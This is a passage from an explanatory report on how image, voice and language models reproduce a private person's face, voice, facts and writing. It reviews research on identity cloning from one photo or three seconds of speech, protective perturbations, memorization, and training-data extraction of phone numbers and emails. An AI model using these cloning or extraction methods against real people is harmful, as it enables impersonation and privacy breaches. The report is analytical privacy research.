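A reference input makes even this training unnecessary. Most published methods have two stages, which Xiong and colleagues call identity extraction and identity injection. An encoder, a network already trained on many other people, turns a photograph of the person into numbers that describe the face. Additional layers then feed these numbers into the image model alongside the user's text, where the numbers guide each step as the model removes noise. IP-Adapter (2023) did this with images in general, and InstantID (2024) could preserve a person's identity from one photograph of their face. Users of the newest commercial models just attach a photograph to their request.

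Models vary widely in how well they reproduce a person's face. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Facial Consistency*, gave each system 100 photographs of people, asked for a new scene with each person, and used a face recognition network to compare the results with the photographs. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.33 for the earlier GPT-Image-1.5. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 0.59, and InfiniteYou, an openly available method that specializes in faces, scored 0.75. Several open methods that try to preserve a person's or object's overall appearance scored below 0.25.

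Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, also gave these models one photograph, but compared the generated faces with an average of several photographs of the person. GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.64 and Nano Banana 2 only 0.50. This test is harder because a model cannot do well just by repeating the expression and lighting of the picture it received. It is also closer to what matters for Lind, whose colleagues know her from more than one angle. The two studies also used different people and requests, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

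Ren and colleagues also found that the likeness fades with repeated editing. GPT-Image-2's similarity score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four rounds of changes to the same picture. It scored 0.56 when the face took up less than a tenth of the picture's height. Fine-tuning a LoRA for each person improved the likeness for several open models but often made the pictures worse. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells a competing method that came out ahead in nearly all of their comparisons, so they had an interest in showing that a single photograph isn't enough. Even so, their scores for GPT-Image-2 suggest that one photograph often produces a recognizable face.

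### Three seconds of speech

Voice cloning works on the same principle. A speech model first learns from recordings of many speakers how people pronounce text and how their voices differ. A user then provides a short recording and a text, and the model reads the text in the recorded voice.

The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a system trained on about 1.5 million hours of audio, or roughly 170 years. A separate speaker encoder turns the reference recording into a vector that represents the voice. The model generates speech in short pieces, each based on the text, the speaker's vector and the sound so far. To strengthen the effect of the text and the voice, it makes one prediction with both and one with neither, then shifts the result further away from the second.

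Developers often test such systems on a benchmark called Seed-TTS-Eval, using reference recordings of about three seconds that were not in the training data. They measure similarity by comparing embeddings of the reference and the clone, much as researchers do with faces. The dots.tts system scored 0.77 in English and 0.81 in Chinese. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports 0.76 and 0.79 for its own system.

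*SemaVoice* (2026), another technical report, gives real speech scores of only 0.73 and 0.76 on this test. This presumably means that the clones match the reference recording more closely than another recording of the same person does. Clones can score higher than real speech without sounding more like the person, because people's voices vary from one recording to the next and a system can gain points by copying the mood, microphone and room of the reference. Small differences between systems mean little, since the English score of one system, F5-TTS, is 0.67 in the dots.tts report and 0.65 in the SemaVoice report.

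Listening tests are better evidence of whether a clone would deceive anyone. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service, ElevenLabs, using two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered yes 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices.

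Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones, when guessing would give 50%, but they also mistook a third of the real voices for AI. None of the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study had any reason to know the speakers. Lind's sister might do better, but she might do worse on a bad phone line when she isn't expecting a fake. Viewers sometimes find AI-generated faces more human than real ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in cloned voices and did not find it.

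Voice cloning works better for some people than for others. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) compared clones of queer and transgender speakers with clones of other speakers. In five of six systems, listeners rated one group's clones as significantly closer to the original voices, but which group varied by system. Someone's risk therefore depends partly on which system an impersonator uses.

### Who can prevent it

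The three routes differ mainly in who controls the samples.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reference input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | A few hundred captioned photographs, for image models from 2022 | 3 to 5 pictures with DreamBooth; often 20 or more for shared LoRAs | One photograph, or about three seconds of speech |
| Who supplies them | The developer, mostly from the web | Whoever fine-tunes the model | The user, with the request |
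| Do the weights change? | Yes, in every copy of the model | Yes, in a new copy or an add-on file | No |
| Who can prevent it | The developer, by filtering images or captions | The provider, if the model runs only on its servers; for open models, hosting sites can only limit sharing | The provider of an online service, by checking uploads and requests; no one, once the software runs on a user's own computer |

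When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, but they still found almost 200 models there made to depict specific people. Civitai banned suggestive depictions of real people, but did not clearly ban models that could produce them if the models' sample images were harmless.

Chen and colleagues propose that hosting sites edit each LoRA before publishing it, so that it can still generate images of the person but not, for example, in a violent scene. Their method takes about 14 seconds per file and does not require the original photographs. They designed it for people who upload a LoRA of themselves and want to limit what others do with it. It would do little for the women in Hawkins and colleagues' data, because the uploader decides what to block, and the researchers found no sign that any of these women had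 consented.

People can also try to protect their photographs before posting them. Protective perturbations are small pixel changes that a viewer barely notices but that distort what a model extracts from the image. Xiong and colleagues allow each color value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and search within this limit for changes that make the generated face as unlike the real one as possible.

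Such protection can quickly become outdated. Xiong and colleagues tested Anti-DreamBooth, an earlier method designed to disrupt fine-tuning, against a version of IP-Adapter that needs no fine-tuning. Anti-DreamBooth reduced the similarity of the generated faces only from 0.58 to 0.55. Their own method reduced it to 0.13, but they had optimized that method against this system. When they tested their method against another system, Infinite-ID, similarity fell only from 0.68 to 0.44.

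Ordinary image processing can also weaken the protection. Saving the protected photographs as compressed JPEG files raised similarity on the IP-Adapter version from 0.13 to 0.34, but made little difference on most of the other systems. The developers tested their own method, and their tests don't cover systems that appeared later. The perturbation in a posted photograph stays the same, so anyone who has saved a copy can wait for a model that it doesn't affect. It is too late for Lind to use this protection, because her friend posted six unprotected photographs and an impersonator needs only one.

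Removing a person from the pretraining data therefore no longer prevents a model from reproducing their face or voice. The 220 people whose voices Barrington and colleagues cloned were volunteers from an online recruitment site, and ElevenLabs had probably not trained its system on many of them. The system could clone them because it had learned from other speakers. Similarly, an image model can draw Lind from an uploaded photograph because it has learned from millions of other faces, and deleting hers would not change that. A developer who wanted to prevent this by removing data would have to remove most pictures of people.

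Some researchers are instead trying to make voice models unable to imitate chosen speakers, which *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) calls speaker identity unlearning. Removing well-known people from the training data can still stop a model from drawing them when a user types only their name. Lind's six photographs are too few for that to be a concern, so her protection depends on whether a service that receives one refuses to use it.

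## How language models learn facts, words and style from one person

A language model trained on text by or about Marta Lind might learn to recite her phone number, answer a question about her employer, or write the way she does. It can learn one of these without the others, and each takes a different amount of text.

### Exact strings

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how often models can continue passages from their training data word for word. They worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

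The success rate rose log-linearly with repetition, model size and prompt length. For each factor, every tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points (19 for model size). The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, so a model may have memorized a string that a short question is unlikely to bring out.

These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately included many heavily repeated passages. The largest model had memorized at least 1% of its whole training set. Guessing explains little of the result, since a GPT-2 model trained on different web text completed only 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

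*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirmed the pattern for repetition and model size. It also found that, among passages with few copies, models memorized structurally complex ones less often. This points to a weakness in both studies. Neither controlled how often each passage appeared, and text that appears hundreds of times on the web may also be easier to predict.

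In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models and adding invented biographies and other texts to the training data. They randomly chose how many copies of each text to add, from 0 to 256. Each biography contains nine details, including a birthday, a nationality and an email address.

When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always got a missing detail right if the prompt included most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. In the easiest version of this test, the model only had to choose the right detail from a list.

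The same number of copies had less effect when Wei and colleagues trained the model on 500 billion tokens. If only the share of the training data matters, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens correspond to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for its 2024 model family, Llama 3. This conversion is rough, since larger models memorize from fewer copies and the experiment covered only a fivefold difference in training data. But it does show that the figure of 16 copies can't be applied to a commercial model.

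Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training. A smaller model no longer reproduced the added texts at the end of training if they had appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout if they appeared only in the last quarter.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) is only weak evidence against the effect of repetition. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on German hospital discharge summaries. How often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. However, their prompts included the first letter of a name, and they counted any output that matched any name in the data. By this measure, the model produced 9,638 matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 after it, so most of the matches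 were probably common names that the model would have guessed anyway.

### Facts

To answer "Where does Marta Lind work?", a model needs an association between her name and the university. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how many documents it takes to create such associations. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born.

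BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. The researchers checked a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so a question with 10 such documents may have only about three that state the fact.

Two checks suggest that models do worse on questions with few relevant documents because the documents are scarce, not because the questions are harder. People who could read the relevant source text did best on these questions. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents for some of the questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many, but changed it little on questions that had few, because the model could rarely answer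 those in the first place.

A model can know some facts about a famous person but not others. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put about 1,400 factual questions to 201 models. For the most prominent institutions and places, the models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but 47% of questions about founding or opening years. Most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. Similarly, a model might know an actor's films but not the actor's birthplace.

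### Why rewording helps more than repetition

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models on short biographies of all the people, then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of them. Finally, they tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half.

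A model trained on one biography per person could recite the text almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the people. Training a larger model on each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order. Changing the order helped more than changing the wording. Accuracy was 70% with the original sentences in five different orders and 41% with five rewordings in a fixed order.

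If every copy of Lind's biography gives her birth date, then her university, then her employer, a model can learn to predict the employer from the details just before it, without associating the employer with her name. That doesn't help the model answer a question about her employer that gives only her name.

The researchers confirmed this by training a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. When the model had been trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier was right almost every time, even before any of the six details appeared.

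Exact copies may work better in real training data than in this experiment. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also got better at answering questions about everyone else. Mixing questions and answers into the original training raised accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person. The web contains plenty of differently worded biographies and questions with answers, so a model may learn from them how to connect facts with names in general. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies could recall some details from a name alone, but when there were many copies, it did better with paraphrases.

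### One person at four levels of exposure

Researchers call each statement of a fact in the training data an exposure. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, distinguishes exposures from passes over the data. A single pass over a large web archive might expose a model a million times to the fact that Washington is the US capital.

The table below is a hypothetical illustration of how a large model might respond if its training data mentioned Lind 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The percentages are based on BLOOM's results at 10 and 10,000 documents and on the assumption that accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in documents.

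| Mentions of Lind | Her employer, in differently worded documents | Her phone number, in identical copies of one page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model almost certainly doesn't know it and may invent one | The model can't recite it |
| 10 | Right about 25% of the time | Very unlikely, even if the prompt quotes the page |
| 100 | Right about 35% of the time | Possible if the prompt quotes the page and the model is very large |
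| 1,000 | Right about 45% of the time | Plausible if the prompt quotes the page, but much less so after an ordinary question |

The percentages may be too high for someone like Lind, because the answers to trivia questions are often famous places or people that a model can guess. They may be too low for today's largest models, which have more parameters than BLOOM. On Li's questions, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Newer models did not do clearly better than older ones of the same size, so results from 2022 are still a reasonable guide after adjusting for model size.

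With one staff page and a handful of other mentions, the real Lind would be somewhere in the first two rows.

### Which names models recognize

Tests on real people fit this picture, though researchers could not count mentions directly in any of them. Staufer and Morehouse's audit of GPT-4o involved ordinary EU residents, but OpenAI does not disclose the model's training data, so nobody can say how often those people appear in it. Li's study covers 345 computer scientists, who have more of a public record, and uses their citations as a rough measure of exposure. A model had to name a researcher's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them.

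Across 140 models, the average recognition rate was 7% for researchers with fewer than 100 citations, 38% for those with 1,000 to 4,999, and 59% for those with at least 10,000. No one with fewer than 50 citations had a rate above 15%. The average includes some very small models, so the best current models would recognize more people. But Li reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

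Citations and a related measure, the h-index, explained only about 35% of the differences between researchers. The models had learned a lot about some people with few citations because those people had created popular software, which others mention in tutorials and blog posts. Those texts repeat the name in many different wordings, and according to Allen-Zhu and Li's results, a model needs that variety to learn facts about a person.

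Models were less likely to recognize researchers with common names, which gives some protection to anyone who would rather not be recognized. After Li adjusted for citations, models recognized 23% of researchers with common East Asian names and 45% of those with unusual names. Some of this gap may come from the citation database, which sometimes credits a researcher with the work of a namesake. If there were dozens of Marta Linds, a model would also have more trouble learning which one works in a university registry.

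### Why little-known names lead to fabrication

A model that has learned nothing about Lind still assigns a probability to every token that could follow her name. Many biographies give a nationality and a profession after the name, so the model is likely to do the same. Once it has generated "Swedish novelist", made-up novel titles become likely. It can generate "I don't know who she is", but only if training has made that reply likely enough.

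How often a model fabricates depends on the question and on the developer. In Li's study, the rate of wrong answers was 37% to 47% for founding years but less than 1% for capital cities, probably because almost any year looks plausible. Later versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus declined to answer much more often than earlier ones, and this caution also led to fewer correct answers.

A model should know very little about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer. The complaint that noyb (2025) filed on his behalf calls him a "regular person" who has never held public office or faced criminal charges. ChatGPT claimed that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond in December 2020, and that he had also tried to kill a third.

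ChatGPT's story got Holmen's home town and number of sons right, and the age gap between them nearly right. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, he took the age gap as a sign that ChatGPT had some accurate information about him. It may have, but the match could also be a coincidence. Suppose a model places one in five invented Norwegians in Trondheim, gives one in five of those three children, and makes all three children boys one time in eight. About one invented story in 200 would then match Holmen's home town and three sons. Many people ask chatbots about themselves, and journalists are most likely to hear from those who get the most disturbing answers.

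Researchers could help settle the question by asking the same model many times about Holmen and about invented Norwegian names, then checking whether Trondheim and three sons come up more often for Holmen. But OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, so the test would require access to that version.

Noyb filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. It argued that OpenAI violated the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and it also suggested a fine.

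The second demand might be hard to meet. If the model had learned nothing about Holmen, it would contain no false record to correct. OpenAI would have to train it on the true facts about him or train it to decline questions about him, and neither fix would help other people with unfamiliar names.

In the complaint, noyb also argues that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office has no real control over the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since become the lead authority instead. Twenty months after the filing, noyb's case page still lists the complaint as pending, and its last entry is from June 2025.

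### Writing style and opinions

Style consists of many small habits, such as sentence length, punctuation and favorite words, and a model can pick up some of these from samples in the prompt. It can then imitate someone's writing without knowing facts about them or repeating their sentences.

A few samples don't seem to be enough for a model to copy an ordinary writer's style. In *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models a small number of texts by each of more than 400 everyday authors and asked for new texts in the same style. The models came fairly close for news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts, where people write more informally. If someone pasted a few of Lind's gardening posts into a chatbot, it would probably produce a believable gardening post, but the post might not sound like her.

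Fine-tuning on much more text can produce a far better imitation. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had both AI models and professionally trained writers imitate award-winning authors in short excerpts. When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's imitations, which cost a median of $81 per author to produce. Lind has a few hundred forum posts rather than whole books, so the results don't establish how much text a convincing imitation of her would take.

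Researchers have also used language models to predict what a person thinks. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcript of each interview. The model then predicted how that person would answer survey questions. Participants had answered the same survey themselves, and answered it again two weeks later.

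The simulations matched people's original answers about 69% of the time. The participants gave the same answers about 81% of the time when asked again, so the researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85%. Simulations based only on facts such as age, gender and political views reached 71% on the same scale. Much of the accuracy therefore came from knowing what similar people tend to think, and the interviews added about 14 points.

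The participants had agreed to these in-depth interviews about their lives and opinions. The researchers supplied the transcripts with each request, so the study reveals little about what a model could do with someone's public data or with what it remembers from training. A model would learn much less about Lind's politics from her old posts about frost and tomatoes than from a two-hour conversation.

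### Inferring traits from someone's posts

A model could still infer facts from her posts that she never stated. In the experiment by Staab and colleagues, models predicted personal traits from Reddit posts included in the prompt. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic maneuver that suggests Melbourne. A model needs no prior knowledge of the writer to infer this, only general knowledge about where drivers make hook turns.

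Models seem to be much worse at inferring traits from posts that they saw only in training. Wei and colleagues also added chat logs to their training data, each under an invented username and written to fit a persona with particular traits. When they gave a model a username and ten possible personas, it chose the right persona about as often as it would by guessing. Models did somewhat better when given a persona and asked to choose among ten usernames. The best model was right 34% of the time if the chats had appeared 64 times in training, compared with 10% by guessing. These models were far smaller than the ones Staab and colleagues used, so a larger model might do better.

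For Lind, the greater risk is that someone copies her old posts into a prompt or that an AI agent finds them online.

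## What extraction tests show

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized someone's details by trying to make it output them. If a model outputs Marta Lind's real phone number, it may have memorized the number from her staff page, guessed it, or copied most of the digits from a fax number in the prompt. Researchers have only recently developed a systematic way to tell these cases apart, and it changes what earlier results on contact details seem to show.

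### Contact details from GPT-2

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), the original study of this kind, tested GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It showed that such models copied very little on average, but with exceptions. Many people had assumed that copying was rare in general, because GPT-2 predicted unseen text almost as well as its training text.

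The researchers had GPT-2 generate 600,000 pieces of text, ranked them by how likely they were to be memorized, and inspected 1,800 of the highest-ranked. They searched the web for matching text, and OpenAI compared the samples with the training data. They found 604 different memorized items. Most were things like news headlines, software licenses and error logs, but 32 included contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. In one case, GPT-2 gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. Some of the memorized text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from.

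GPT-2 sometimes produced strangers' details, but the researchers were not looking for anyone in particular, so their results don't show that someone could have used it to find a chosen person's number. The results also can't show how much GPT-2 had memorized in total, because the researchers inspected only a small part of the output.

Some of the samples combined memorized text about different people, so an answer can be false even if every part of it comes from real documents. One sample contained a news story about the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the murderer.

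Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely output. A string is k-eidetic memorized (after eidetic, or photographic, memory) if it is extractable and appears in at most k training documents. If Lind's number were extractable and appeared only on her staff page and in two conference programs, it would be 3-eidetic memorized. Low values of k are more worrying for privacy because they mean a model can memorize a string from very few documents. GPT-2 output the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document.

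However, k counts documents, not repetitions within them. One of the study's examples, a random string of 87 characters, also came from a single document, but that document contained it 10 times. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the data about 12 times over, so the string came up roughly 120 times in training.

### One try or a thousand

In the standard test, called discoverable extraction, researchers give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the ending exactly. Subramani and colleagues ran this test on the Pythia models, and later studies mostly use it.

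In these tests, the model usually picks the most likely token at every step, so it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Chatbots normally choose with some randomness. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the correct token was Pythia's first choice at 49 of 50 positions and its second choice at the other. The standard test counted this as a failure because the model chose the wrong token at that position and never returned to the original text. If it had chosen with some randomness, it would have produced the whole ending 16.2% of the time.

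Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many tries it would take. If each try produces the ending with probability q, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if its chance of appearing at least once in n tries is at least p. For example, a passage with a probability of 0.001 per try has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tries. Researchers don't need to run these tries, because they can calculate the per-try probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens.

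They applied this to 10,000 passages from the Enron email archive, which is part of Pythia's training data. In the standard test, the version with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 1.3% of them. With unlimited tries, the figure rose to 9.04%. But with only a handful of tries, fewer than 1.3% of the passages had at least a 50% chance of appearing. The extraction rates that developers publish for new models usually come from the standard test, so they can understate what a persistent attacker could extract and overstate what an ordinary user would see. The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B did worse than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B in the standard test but better with repeated tries.

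Getting the right answer once in many tries is only useful to someone who can recognize it. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can check some sensitive strings, such as credit card numbers, elsewhere. Lind's phone number would be harder to check, since a stranger might have to call hundreds of wrong numbers before reaching her.

### Telling memorization from guessing

A model without any information about Lind would also give her three-digit office extension a probability of 0.001. It would have a 63% chance of printing the correct extension at least once in 1,000 tries, so a single success is weaker evidence that a model learned the extension when the test allows more tries.

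Hayes and colleagues checked for this by running the same test on emails that Pythia had not trained on, from a 2007 collection used in spam research. Of the Enron passages, 4.4% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The size of this difference suggests that most of the Enron results reflect memorization. But the two collections contain different kinds of email, and one may be easier to predict.

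In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) formalize this kind of check as a matched comparison. They test passages that the model may have memorized alongside control passages that it cannot have seen, such as passages written after its training data ended. The controls should resemble the other passages in source, format and length, and both groups go through the same procedure. The controls' scores then show how well a model can do just because text is predictable.

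In an extreme case, the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. A good model will succeed whether or not it trained on the passage, so its success isn't evidence of memorization. The problem is less obvious with one earlier method, which searched for a short, unusual prompt that would make a model output a chosen quotation and treated success as a sign of memorization. The method found such a prompt for Llama 2 and a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues then got the same model to output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't establish that.

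To measure how unusual a passage's score is, they calculate a conformal p-value. With N controls, it is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 9 of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage in question, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the passage were unseen, like the controls, it would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so it would reach the top ten 1% of the time. A researcher who accepts only p-values of 0.01 or less therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. With 999 controls, the p-value cannot be below 0.001, so a threshold below that requires more controls.

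This guarantee applies to each passage separately. If a researcher tested 10,000 phone numbers that the model had not seen, about 100 would pass at the 1% level. The guarantee also depends on finding good controls. For Lind's work email, these might be the addresses of colleagues who joined the university after the model's training data ended. If the model completes their addresses as easily as hers, its success with hers is not evidence that it memorized anything.

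Cooper and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in that data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were not. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the unseen passages, the false-positive floor. Predictability can therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 divided by 7.54), although the test can't identify which ones.

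When the model had to produce 50 tokens, the rate fell to 0.74% and the floor to 0.04%. Even that floor was probably too high, since it came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. The longer test therefore gave much better evidence of memorization. The researchers also scored passages by their exact probabilities, allowing a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting false positives, they found memorization rates of 2.64% for the 50-token endings and 1.06% for the 10-token ones.

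A correct phone number can be good evidence of memorization even though it is also short, because the last four digits are usually hard to predict. Someone who knew all the other digits would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing them. Ten tokens of Wikipedia prose, by contrast, are often easy to predict. A correct number is weak evidence mainly when the prompt already reveals most of it.

### Memorized text that never comes out

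Cooper and colleagues also tested how much of four books Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's 2024 models, had memorized. They compared each book with a newer one by the same author that came out after the model's training. For every stretch of 50 tokens, they calculated the probability that the model would produce it after the preceding 50. They used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for memorization in the older one. Before setting the threshold, they had to remove quotations from the newer books, because the quoted texts could be in the training data. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

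The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, which are so small because each is a product of 50 probabilities. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.38 gives the whole passage a probability of about 10⁻²¹. No original passage in the control books scored higher than that. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

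Most of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand tries per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 tries.

The evidence is weaker for passages just above the threshold, because each threshold comes from a single control book and has no known false-positive rate. But when the researchers made the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of the book still passed, so an unlucky choice of control book can't easily explain the result.

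Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and that a model will almost certainly output within a realistic number of tries. The distinction also matters for personal data, because a model could have memorized Lind's phone number in a way researchers can measure, even though no user would ever see it.

### Phone numbers and email addresses

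Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined how much of the apparent memorization of contact details comes from clues in the prompt. They tested three older multilingual mGPT models, which have up to 13 billion parameters and public training data. They searched that data for email addresses and phone numbers linked to a person's name, in 32 languages, and gave the models the 100 tokens before each address or number.

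The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. To measure how much the prompt had given away, the researchers calculated the cue overlap:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here, s is the correct answer, p is the prompt, LCS is the length of the longest unbroken string that s and p share, and |s| is the length of the answer. The researchers ignored capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For email addresses, they left out endings such as ".com", calculated the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, and averaged the two results, weighted by length.

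Suppose Lind's address is m.lind@northfield.example and the prompt contains "Marta Lind, Northfield University". The first part of the address becomes "mlind", and the prompt contains four of its five letters in a row, so the overlap is 0.8. The prompt also contains all ten letters of "northfield", so the overlap for the second part is 1. The weighted average is 0.93, and a model could easily guess the address. If Lind's phone number is 555 0143 and the prompt gives her fax number as 555 0142, six of the seven digits match and the overlap is 0.86.

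Correct answers came almost entirely from prompts like these. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses that the model completed and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. In cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language. The researchers also inspected the correct phone numbers by hand and found that the prompt often contained a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits.

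The models did even worse when the prompt contained a person's name but not the original text. The largest one got about 0.06% of the email addresses right, and most of these were Gmail addresses built from the person's name.

A high overlap doesn't rule out memorization, since a model can memorize an address that it could also have guessed. The most important evidence is therefore a comparison with 16,826 examples that the models had not trained on. At every level of overlap, the models completed about as many of these as of their training examples, which suggests that memorization contributed very little to the results.

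Memorization may still have contributed. One email address that the largest model completed had no overlap with the prompt, and one English phone number had an overlap of only 0.2. These two are better candidates for memorization than the hundreds of correct answers with high overlap.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the privacy risk. Their evidence supports this well for the models they tested, but the conclusion may not hold for much larger ones, which tend to memorize more. They also studied only contact details from pretraining data. Overlap with the prompt can help explain how a model produces an email address, which often contains its owner's name, but it could not explain a correct date of birth or diagnosis in the same way.

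### Studies that find more leakage

Tests on other models have found much higher rates. Subramani and colleagues' figure for the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, 13.6%, is more than ten times the mGPT rate for email addresses. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, correctly completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses (about 15%) and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers (about 17%) when given the 200 tokens before each one in its training data.

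Nazare and colleagues then translated the prompts into French, Italian, Spanish and German. With French prompts, GPT-J completed only 18 phone numbers. Llama 3.2 3B, which its developer trained on more languages, completed 388 in English and 111 in French. The researchers searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the models had probably not been trained on them. The researchers conclude that models can reveal memorized details in a language other than the original document's.

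The successes with translated prompts are not strong evidence for this. Translation usually leaves names, company names and fax numbers unchanged, so a model could still use them to guess the answer. The study did not control for these shared cues or compare the results with those for contact details the model had not seen in training. It is also unclear whether the Llama model trained on these documents.

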